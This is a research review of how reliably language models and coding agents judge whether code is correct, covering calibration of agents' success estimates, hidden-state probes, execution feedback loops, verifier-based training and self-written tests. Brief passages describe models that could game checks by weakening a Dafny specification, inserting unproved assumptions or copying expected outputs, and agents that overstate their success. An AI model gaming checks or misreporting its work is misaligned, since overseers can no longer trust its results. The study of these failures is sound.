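gpt-oss can probably judge code better than its one-word verdicts suggest, since it is a reasoning model that had to answer without reasoning. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it reason raised its balanced accuracy modestly, from 62.4% to 67.8%, and used about 1,100 extra tokens (pieces of text) per program.

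The table also pools problems of different difficulty, so its gains may overstate what resampling would achieve. Campos and colleagues' work on hidden states gives some reason to suspect they do.

### Asking how likely success is

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues had agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects that typically affect several files. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after it ended. The estimating agent could explore the project's files but could not run the tests, so it too was judging code by reading it.

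| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After working on the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time on average but succeeded 22% of the time. Agents' confidence fell as they worked, especially Claude Opus 4.5's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The drop was therefore almost useless for predicting whether a given run would succeed, even where it brought average confidence closer to the actual success rate.

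*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate. It recommends using that confidence to rank cases but not as a probability. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, even the ranking was poor. For a random pair of one success and one failure, guessing would rank the success higher 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates after the work did so 58% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5's 55% and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%.

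Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better, at 62%, 64% and 53%, even though the agent had less information then. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch (a proposed set of changes to the code) draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task was to make a browser support a new dark-mode setting. Before the work, the agent warned that it would be hard to know the setting's exact name without an outside reference, and gave a 45% chance of success. After reading the finished patch, it found the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

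None of the differences between the before and after results was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 49% to 78% before the work and from 42% to 67% after it, and GPT-5.2 Codex's intervals overlapped even more. The results changed in the same direction for all three models, but with 100 tasks, and only 22 successes for Gemini 3 Pro, that is only suggestive. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch didn't noticeably help.

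Estimates made after the work were best calibrated when the agent was told to look for bugs. One explanation is that an agent asked whether a patch is correct looks for signs that it is, and a plausible patch has many. In a task for the book catalogue Open Library, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, correctly found that a later function would still leave the new field out of the output, and gave 25%.

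But when estimates are all too high, any change that lowers them all improves calibration. That seems to be all that happened with GPT-5.2 Codex. The request lowered its estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed, so the gap between the two groups barely changed. Kaddour and colleagues got far better calibration for this model by adjusting its ordinary estimates with a formula. This wouldn't have helped an agent decide much either, because an agent that gave every patch a 35% chance of working would be perfectly calibrated on these tasks but unable to tell which patches to keep.

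The request may also have improved the other two models' judgment. It lowered Claude Opus 4.5's estimates by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 5 and 18, though neither difference was statistically significant. The bug hunt cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. If an agent uses the bug hunt to accept or reject code rather than to estimate a probability, Jin and Chen's results suggest that it will reject more working programs.

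### What hidden states add

A model's stated verdict on a program may not reflect everything the model has computed about it. While processing text, a model produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a simple predictor to estimate from these numbers whether a program is correct.

In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) showed four small open models a correct and a wrong program for the same task and recorded the difference between the hidden states. They extracted the main direction in which the states differed across many such pairs. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. The models then had to pick the one correct program out of four.

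On BigCodeBench, the hidden-state score picked the correct program 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% to 41% for the better of two ways of asking the model for its confidence. When its direction came from a different collection of beginners' problems, the hidden-state score kept a clear advantage only on Mistral, with 48% compared with 29% for stated confidence. On the other three models, the two methods were within about two points of each other.

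The direction may also partly reflect who wrote the code, because the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models wrote all the wrong ones. A further experiment avoids this problem by ranking programs that a model wrote itself. In that experiment, the best version of the method improved the success rate on BigCodeBench by 51.1% in relative terms, but choosing a program at random improved it by 32.5%.

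Campos and colleagues tested the effect of changing problems more directly. They compared a predictor trained on hidden states with the probability the model assigned to "yes". The table shows how often each gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one, with programs from different problems mixed together.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Hidden states | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
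| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 66% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 70% | 82% |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 79% | 72% |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench | 58% | 65% |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | 69% | 72% |

The hidden states gave better predictions than the probability of "yes" on the benchmark that supplied the training data. On a new benchmark, the probability of "yes", which needs no training, was about as good or better.

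Predicting whether the model's own verdict was right was even more fragile. For gpt-oss, the hidden-state predictor ranked right verdicts above wrong ones 83% of the time on LiveCodeBench, but 48% of the time, no better than chance, when Campos and colleagues applied it to BigCodeBench. A more elaborate method, which looks for the part of the hidden state that determines the verdict, transferred better for Qwen3-Coder when only the programming language changed, but it brought no consistent benefit for gpt-oss or on a new benchmark.

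Much of the predictors' accuracy comes from detecting how difficult the problem is. For Qwen3-Coder, a predictor that read the hidden state before the model wrote any code scored 89%, the same as one that read it while the model judged the finished program. On pairs of programs for the same problem, the scores fell to 51% and 55%. The gpt-oss predictor scored 77% on such pairs, but only 61% when the programming language changed. An agent could use these predictions to decide which tasks need the most testing, but they would be a poor guide to whether the latest edit had fixed the bug.

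## Feedback from execution and sound verifiers

Running a program shows what it does with a given input, regardless of the model's judgment. A model may predict that `list(set(xs))` keeps the original order, but Python still returns `[1,3]` for `[3,1,3]`. Someone still has to choose the input and know what the output should be.

### The execute-and-revise loop

In the basic loop, a model writes a program, runs it on some tests, reads the results, revises the program and runs it again. The loop ends when the program passes or the model runs out of attempts.

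Such a loop can raise accuracy through selection or repair. Selection keeps a program that passes and discards those that fail. It needs only the pass/fail result, and it would work even if every new attempt ignored the previous ones. Repair uses the error message or the wrong output to fix the program.

A rise in accuracy after revision doesn't show whether the model used the feedback to repair its program or just benefited from a second attempt. Suppose a model's programs are correct 40% of the time and the tests are always accurate. If the model starts from scratch after each failure, a second attempt raises its success rate to 64%, since it solves 40% of the remaining 60%. A loop that reaches 64% after one revision may therefore involve no skill at repair, and one that reaches 55% is worse than starting again. In practice, the gain from a fresh attempt would be somewhat smaller, since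 failed tasks tend to be harder.

If the loop stops as soon as a sound verifier accepts a program, the model can't change a correct first program, so accuracy can't fall, however badly the model repairs. Huang and colleagues gave their models the same protection by stopping revision once an answer matched the correct label, and they called preventing such harmful changes "the key to ensuring the success of self-correction".

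Incomplete tests protect correct programs too, provided that their expected outputs are right, although they also accept some wrong ones.

### Self-Debug and CRITIC

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the loop with and without execution. In one version, the model explained its program line by line, then revised it using the explanation and the test results. It could do this for up to ten rounds, though most successful runs took no more than three. Without execution, the model had to decide from the code alone whether to revise it.

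The TransCoder benchmark had 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python, and the model saw all ten tests for each. MBPP had 500 short Python problems with three tests each, and the model saw only one of the three. The table gives the share of problems solved with whichever form of feedback worked best. Codex here is an early OpenAI code model, not the later agent of that name.

| Model and benchmark | First program | Loop without execution | Loop with execution |
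|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4% | 83.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1% | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6% | 69.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8% | 76.4% | 80.6% |

Execution helped in every row. Without it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to overestimate the correctness of their first programs. The MBPP results are better evidence than the TransCoder results, because the TransCoder loop could keep revising a program until it passed the same tests used to score it.

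The content of the errors mattered more on TransCoder than on MBPP. When GPT-4 was told only that its program was wrong, its score on MBPP rose from 72.8% to 78.8%, close to the 80.6% it reached with fuller feedback. On TransCoder, the same minimal feedback raised its score only from 77.3% to 80.9%, while showing it the test results raised the score to 88.8%. More than 30% of the successful fixes on TransCoder dealt with differences between C++ and Python. For example, integer division of −7 by 2 gives −3 in C++ and −4 in Python. A failed test shows such a discrepancy directly, so the model doesn't have to recall it when reading the code.

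Selecting among several programs could help as much as debugging one. Chen and colleagues had Codex write ten programs for each MBPP problem, kept those that passed the visible test, and chose one whose outputs matched those of the most other programs. This solved 72.2% of the problems, slightly more than debugging a single program did. Debugging the chosen program raised the figure to 75.6%.

An interpreter is less useful when there is no expected output to compare against. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), models wrote short Python programs to solve mathematics problems, then criticised and corrected them up to four times. The interpreter returned either an error message or the program's answer, but not whether the answer was correct, so a program that added where it should have subtracted would run without an error.

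| Model and benchmark | First program | Critique without interpreter | Critique with interpreter | Only wrong programs revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1% | 68.3% | 72.2% | 77.4% |
| text-davinci-003, SVAMP | 84.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 91.0% |
| text-davinci-003, TabMWP | 64.6% | 84.9% | 87.6% | 95.0% |
| ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| ChatGPT, SVAMP | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
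| ChatGPT, TabMWP | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 94.0% |

On these problems, the interpreter added at most 3.9 points to what critique achieved without it, although Gou and colleagues stress the importance of outside feedback. On TabMWP, whose problems involve tables, critique alone produced nearly all of the large gain. A search engine helped more on factual questions. On one set of these, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with Google search and to 55.2% without it. One would expect this, because a search can return the fact that the model lacks.

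For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to restrict revision to wrong programs. On SVAMP, text-davinci-003 lost 3.3 points when it decided for itself what to revise, even with the interpreter, but gained 7 points when it could revise only wrong programs. Execution alone did not protect correct programs from revision, because there was no expected output to compare with the result.

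### Repair or a fresh attempt

Each revision uses a model call that could have produced a new program instead. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones. A model wrote several programs, and for each one that failed, it received the error, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repair. The baseline was the same model writing the same total number of programs, all from scratch. In both cases, a task counted as solved if any program passed all of the task's tests.

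On 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark of interview and competition programming problems, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how its attempts were split between writing new programs and repairing them. Ten initial programs with one repair each, up to 20 programs in all, had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 programs without repair. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had only 0.97 times the success rate of 22 programs without repair. The best split beat the no-repair baseline by about 8%. GPT-3.5 gained only marginally on the full set but up to 34% on the competition problems.

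Olausson and colleagues suggest that generating more initial programs makes it more likely that one is close enough to correct to repair. If so, an agent that keeps patching one bad design is using its attempts poorly.

They also found that explaining why a program failed was a weak point in the loop. A failing test shows that a program is wrong, and on which input, but not why. To test how much the explanation mattered, they had experienced programmers write two explanations for each of 40 failing GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. With its own explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed, compared with 52.6% with the programmers'. On competition problems, the figures were 3.67% and 14.67%.

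GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7. The programmers expressed uncertainty in 7 explanations, and GPT-4 in none. As in Tyen and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2, the model could make more repairs when given better diagnoses than its own. Execution detected the errors but left much of the work of finding their causes.

These models are from 2023, and GPT-5.5's much higher repair rate in Luo and colleagues' study suggests that the older models' figures are a poor guide to current performance. The comparison between repair and fresh attempts on the same budget is still useful, and reports of successful debugging can easily omit it.

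### Training on execution feedback

Models can also learn to use the feedback. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama models to do this on competition problems from the CodeContests benchmark. A model had up to three attempts at each problem and saw the results of the public tests after each failed attempt. Once it passed those tests or ran out of attempts, it received a reward of 1 if its final program passed all the public and private tests, and −1 otherwise. The private tests prevented the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its program.

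The table compares three independent attempts with three attempts in the loop, on problems outside the training set.

| Model | Three fresh attempts | Three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Before training, feedback gave almost no benefit over fresh attempts at an equal budget. The Llama models often returned the same program even though the feedback pointed out an error. After training, revising with feedback scored 9.8 points higher than fresh attempts for the larger model and 6.3 points higher for the smaller one.

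This could have been because the trained models merely varied their attempts more. Gehring and colleagues tested this by replacing the feedback with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, while still ending the loop when a program passed the public tests. The models then repaired far fewer errors, and a single run was less likely to end in a correct program. But the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. The models had learned both to vary their attempts and to use feedback to repair errors, and using feedback mattered most when they had only one run.

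The advantage was smaller on HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with extra tests that Liu and colleagues wrote. Training raised the 70B model's score with feedback from 75.0% to 80.4%, but its score on fresh attempts rose just as much, so feedback gave a 1.8-point advantage over fresh attempts both before and after training. On this benchmark, training seems to have improved the model's programming rather than its use of feedback.

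### Training against a program verifier

A program verifier can replace the tests, and its acceptance then covers every input. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer supplies a specification, the code, and annotations that help prove the code meets the specification. A typical annotation is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. The verifier derives the claims that need proof, called proof obligations, and reports those it could not prove.

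*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, against such a verifier. The model received a specification and had up to 20 turns to write the code and its proof, read the verifier's reports and revise. On held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written programs, the share it verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The 93.5% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers reported the version of the model that did best on those same problems. Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% without this training.

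Much of the gain came from the detail in the verifier's reports. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, a reward based only on the verdict is the same for each attempt, so the model learns nothing. Ma and colleagues therefore gave credit for the share of proof obligations that an attempt satisfied, plus a large bonus for a complete proof. When they rewarded only complete proofs, the model reached 71.0%. A second model, trained only to write annotations, also tried to finish each proof. Without the second model, the first reached 88.7%.

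A verifier checks a program only against the specification it is given, so a model could pass by deleting the hardest requirement or inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. In the duplicate-removal task, `list(set(xs))` would be provably correct if the specification no longer mentioned order. Ma and colleagues compared each submitted specification with the original and searched for unproved assumptions. A program that passed by changing the specification scored lower than a partial proof of the original one.

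A proof can also be about the wrong program. In another experiment, the agent had to fix an issue in a real Python project and write a separate, verified program that captured the required behaviour. The verifier checked the separate program, not the fix. Before training on this combined task, the agent completed the verification in 76.1% of cases, but only 59.6% of its fixes passed the project's hidden tests, so in at least 16.5% of cases the proof succeeded and the fix failed. Training raised the two figures to 88.1% and 72.5%, which left a gap of 15.6 percentage points.

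The verifier also rejects correct code if the proof is incomplete. In 165 of 1,589 held-out episodes on DafnyBench, the agent's submission failed, but the same code passed after the second model rewrote the annotations. The guarantee that a correct first answer survives therefore holds only when its proof is complete. An agent that mistook a missing annotation for a bug could still break working code, although the verifier would not accept the broken version.

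### More attempts against incomplete tests

Most software has tests but no formal specification, so extra attempts may find either a correct program or a wrong one that passes the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that the limit on resampling applies here too. However many attempts a model makes, its accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks.

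Suppose a model attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and stops working on each task once a program passes the tests. On an easy task, 80 of every 100 programs are correct and the rest fail the tests. On a hard task, 2 of every 100 are correct, 2 are wrong but pass, and 96 fail. The last column of the table shows a score that adds one point for each correct program and subtracts four for each wrong program that passed.

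| Attempts allowed per task | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 98% | 37 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 96% | 42 |
| 10 | 58.4 | 8.4 | 87% | 25 |
| Unlimited | 75.0 | 25.0 | 75% | −25 |

These tests reject about 98% of the wrong programs on the hard tasks, but half of the programs they accept there are wrong, because the model writes correct programs only as often as wrong ones that pass. The model's accuracy can't exceed 75% with these tests, so a stronger model that was right 80% of the time with one attempt per task would beat it. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, this model should stop after two attempts. With a sound verifier, it could continue until it had solved every task.

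Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests to accept programs and larger test sets to check whether they were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

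On HumanEval, the rate of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks early, so later attempts went mostly to the hard ones. With the same penalty of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks. False acceptances rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain why. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the problem.

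An agent could use the number of failed attempts to help decide whether to stop. In the example, 98% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct, but a program that first passes on the tenth is correct only half the time, because by then almost all the unsolved tasks are hard. Stroebl and colleagues studied fresh attempts rather than repairs. But an agent that keeps editing until its tests pass also gives wrong programs many chances to pass, and it can read the expected outputs while it edits.

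## Tests that the model writes for itself

Most requests to a coding agent come without a complete set of tests. A user describes a bug or asks for a feature, and the project's existing tests seldom cover behaviour that nobody has built yet. To test its new code, the agent therefore often has to write the tests too, including their expected outputs.

When a model writes its own test, it has to judge whether the test's expected output is right instead of whether the program is right. This can be easier, because the expected output is for a single input rather than every input the program must handle, and the model can choose an input small enough to work out by hand. But the model still has to do the task for that input, which for some tasks is hard even when the input is small.

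A model can also misread the task the same way in both the code and the test. For example, if it overlooks order in the duplicate-removal task, it may write `list(set(xs))` and expect `[1,3]` from `[3,1,3]`, so the incorrect code passes. A mistake in the test alone makes a correct program fail.

### Wrong tests and correct programs

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm such mistakes do. Each of four models from 2024 wrote a program and ten tests for each problem, using only the problem's description. If the program failed any test, the model revised it, up to twice.

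When GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each HumanEval problem, 90% of the expected outputs were right, but only 59% of the problems had all ten right. If the errors had been independent, that share would have been about 34%, so the errors must have clustered in certain problems, probably the ones GPT-4o had misinterpreted. With 15 tests per problem, the share with no errors fell to 52%.

The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved after two rounds, scored with the larger test set that Liu and colleagues wrote. "Details" means the model saw the input, the expected output and the program's actual output for a failed test.

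| Model | First program | Correct tests supplied, details | Own tests, pass or fail only | Own tests, details | Own inputs, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Every model improved with supplied tests and got worse with tests it wrote itself. The loop revised only programs that had failed a test, so a net loss means the models broke correct programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with 16 fewer correct programs out of 164 when given the details.

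Most failures on these easy problems were false alarms. A correct program fails whenever one of the expected outputs is wrong, and GPT-4o wrote at least one wrong output on about 41 of every 100 problems. Only about 12 of every 100 first programs were wrong. Even if all 12 were written for problems with faulty tests, about 29 correct programs would still have failed.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, which means it usually left such programs intact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell four times as much although its tests were almost as accurate, so it probably changed correct programs more readily.

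A wrong test can lead a model to break a correct program, as happened with GPT-4o on HumanEval/135, which asks for a function called `can_arrange`. GPT-4o's first program was correct, but one of the tests it wrote had an expected output of 1 where the right answer was 4. When the program failed that test, GPT-4o changed its correct interpretation of the task to fit the test and produced a wrong program.

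Models lost less when they learned only that a test had failed, probably because they then went back to the task description instead of aiming for a specific wrong output.

The last column of the table shows what happened when Chen and colleagues withheld both the expected outputs and the pass/fail results. They ran the program on the model's own inputs and showed the model a trace, which lists the values of the variables before and after each block of code. The model then had to decide whether the program was behaving correctly. On HumanEval/135, GPT-4o followed the trace, found that it matched the description, and kept its correct program. The main benefit of traces was that they rarely did harm. The gains were tiny, since 0.6 points is a single problem.

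Traces weren't always the best feedback. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.6% with traces, but to 49.1% when it learned only whether its own tests had passed. More of its first programs were wrong there, so a failed test was more likely to indicate a real fault. Traces still worked best for the other three models, but raised their accuracy by less than a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 49.3% when it saw the details of its failed tests.

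### Can models tell which of their tests are wrong?

Wrong tests would matter less if models could recognise them. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge test cases for AtCoder competition problems. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, accepted up to 90% of the official cases, but these were all correct, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. When the models judged their own cases, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones.

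Zhang and colleagues also ran the models' programs on tests the models wrote themselves. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests. When the model generated random inputs and the official solution supplied the outputs, its programs passed at most 5% more often. This suggests that the expected outputs caused most of the false acceptances, although the two sets of tests also had different inputs.

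Some programs passed every test their model had written for a problem, even though the model never solved that problem. The models' programs also failed some of these tests, so the tests caught some real faults. An agent can learn something from failing its own test if it checks the test before changing the program.

### Finding an input that exposes the fault

A test also needs an input on which the faulty program goes wrong. For recent models, finding such an input seems harder than working out the expected output.

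*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with 173 faulty programs that language models had written for 76 LiveCodeBench problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. For each one, 12 models had to write a test that it would fail and a correct program would pass. In one condition the models were told that the program was faulty, and in the other they first had to decide whether it was. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

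| The model... | Told of the fault | Had to discover it |
|---|---|---|
| judged the program faulty | not asked | 71.4% |
| also gave a valid input | 86.4% | 68.3% |
| gave a valid input and its correct output | 78.1% | 57.2% |
| gave a valid input that exposes the fault | 63.8% | 55.9% |
| gave an exposing input and its correct output | 61.3% | 49.9% |

When the models knew of the fault, 86.4% of their inputs were valid but only 63.8% exposed it. Once they had an exposing input, they gave the correct output 96% of the time. These results are consistent with those on HumanEval. A model that can find the exposing input has probably understood the problem well enough to work out the answer, and a single wrong output in a set of ten tests is enough to make a correct program fail.

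An agent deciding whether its work is finished has to discover any fault itself, because nobody tells it that one exists. This lowered success rates by amounts that varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 79.8% to 75.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 68.8% to 48.0%, and that of GPT-5 nano, a small model, from 52.0% to 17.9%.

The scores for finding faults appear to cover only faulty programs, so they don't show how often the models would have rejected correct ones. The programs were also unusually hard to judge, since Bansal and colleagues chose problems that most of a group of earlier models failed to solve. The benchmark measures only reasoning, whereas an agent could run the program on many inputs and look for suspicious results.

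Writing a test first did not help with repairs either. Models that knew a program was faulty repaired it 47.6% of the time without a test and 41.6% when they wrote one first. A bad test can mislead the repair, as it did on HumanEval/135. But even on cases where the model's own test was good, the repair rate was 64.2% with the test and 63.9% without it.

### Agreement between programs and tests

If a single program or test can't be trusted, a model can write several and look for agreement. In CodeT, which Chen, Tao and colleagues cite as an earlier method, a model writes many programs and many tests for the same task. CodeT then favours programs that agree with one another and with many of the tests, so one wrong expected output doesn't necessarily rule out a correct program.

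Suppose a model writes ten programs and three of them are correct. If the other seven each go wrong in a different way, the three correct programs form the largest group of programs that agree, and the method can find them even though most are wrong. But if all seven contain the same misreading, they form the largest group. The tests probably contain it too, so the wrong programs may also pass more tests than the correct ones.

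Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, do without expected outputs altogether. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently give different outputs on a randomly generated input. If the outputs differ, at least one program must be wrong. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong is at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong, so

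incoherence ≤ 2 × error

where error is the probability that one of the model's programs gives a wrong output on such an input.

Suppose that on some input 70% of a model's programs return one answer and 30% return another. Two programs then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the error on that input must be at least 21%. The true error is 30% if the majority is right, 70% if the minority is right, and 100% if neither is. Incoherence can't be used to tell these cases apart.

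Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 models. With ten programs per task, disagreement among them revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval, with no false alarms. Writing 50 programs instead of ten raised the detection rate by eight percentage points but took five times as much compute.

There are no false alarms here only because each input has exactly one correct output. If the user hadn't cared about order when removing duplicates, `[1,3]` and `[3,1]` would both have been correct, and two correct programs could have disagreed.

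Programs that agree can still be wrong, however. If every program contains the same mistake, incoherence is zero no matter how large the error. In these experiments, about a third of the tasks with errors went undetected. Zhang and colleagues compared which official tests each faulty program passed and failed, and found evidence that models do repeat their mistakes. Most pairs of model-written programs had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical results, and programs by the same model were even more similar. Faulty programs written by people varied more. The measure exaggerates similarity somewhat, because two programs that pass nearly all the tests score highly even if they fail different ones.

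Combining programs from several models produced a wider range of errors, and combining their test inputs caught more faulty programs. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models judge other model families' answers better than their own. But a vague request could still lead all the models to misinterpret it in the same way.

### Do agents that write tests solve more tasks?

The experiments so far used short, self-contained problems. Agents working on real projects can choose whether to write tests, and *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined that choice. Six models attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects. All six used mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program that recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide how.

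The table shows how often each model wrote a new test file and how many tasks it solved. The last two columns, calculated from the study's totals, give averages over the tasks in which the model wrote test files. An assertion raises an error if a stated condition is false, while a print displays a value for the model to read.

| Model | Wrote test files | Solved | Assertions per task | Prints per task |
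|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved more tasks than three models that nearly always did. This comparison is little evidence about the value of tests, because the models differ in many other ways and a stronger model may need fewer tests.

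To compare each model with and without new test files, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write them and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to. GPT-5.2 began writing them on 93.2% of the 500 tasks but solved 359, the same number as before. It solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved, while producing 19.8% more output. Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer tasks than before, Kimi K2 Thinking 13 fewer and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner nine fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant.

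Test files may still be useful. Both models that had to stop writing them solved fewer tasks, and the confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. A six-point loss would matter to most users, but some might accept a smaller one because Kimi K2 Thinking processed 49.0% less input without test files. Each model also attempted each task only once per prompt, and some comparisons mixed versions of the agent software.

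DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner's results are weak evidence that writing test files helped. On the 373 tasks where it wrote test files in the first run but none in a later run, it failed 49 that it had previously solved and solved 28 that it had previously failed. But its success rate on these tasks was unusually high in the first run, and some of that success may have been luck that would not have lasted even if it had written test files again.

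The study also doesn't show that agents can do without checking, because it counted only new Python files whose names mark them as tests. An agent could run the project's existing tests or try out a function with a single command, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work on far more than 2.4% of the tasks.

Many of the files that did count as tests were not tests in the usual sense. Overall, the files contained about five print statements for every assertion, and around 70% to 78% of the print statements displayed results, intermediate values or similar content. A model can print a value without first specifying the expected output. This avoids rejecting correct code because of a wrong assertion, much as traces did, but the model still has to detect when a printed value is wrong.

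### Tests that reproduce a bug

A bug report gives an agent more useful information than a request for a new program, because it describes behaviour that is already wrong. The agent can write a test that fails because of the bug and then edit the code until the test passes.

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) first examined whether better reproduction tests lead to better fixes. Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 solved 74 of 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified when it wrote its own reproduction tests. It solved 71, 71 and 73 when each of three specialised test generators wrote the tests instead.

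They also divided the tests by whether they still failed after the official fix. A valid test fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code. A test that fails on both probably has a wrong expected output or some other error. The table shows how many more or fewer bugs the agent solved with each generator's test than with its own.

| Test generator | Bugs with a valid test | Change in bugs solved | Bugs with a test that fails on both | Change in bugs solved |
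|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Otter++ | 50 | −1 | 50 | −2 |
| Issue2Test | 42 | 0 | 58 | −3 |
| AssertFlip | 70 | +2 | 30 | −3 |

Tests that rejected even the official fix seem to have misled the agent slightly, and valid tests barely helped. The differences amount to only a few bugs and weren't tested for significance, so chance could explain them. The baseline agent also wrote reproduction tests, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent would do without them.

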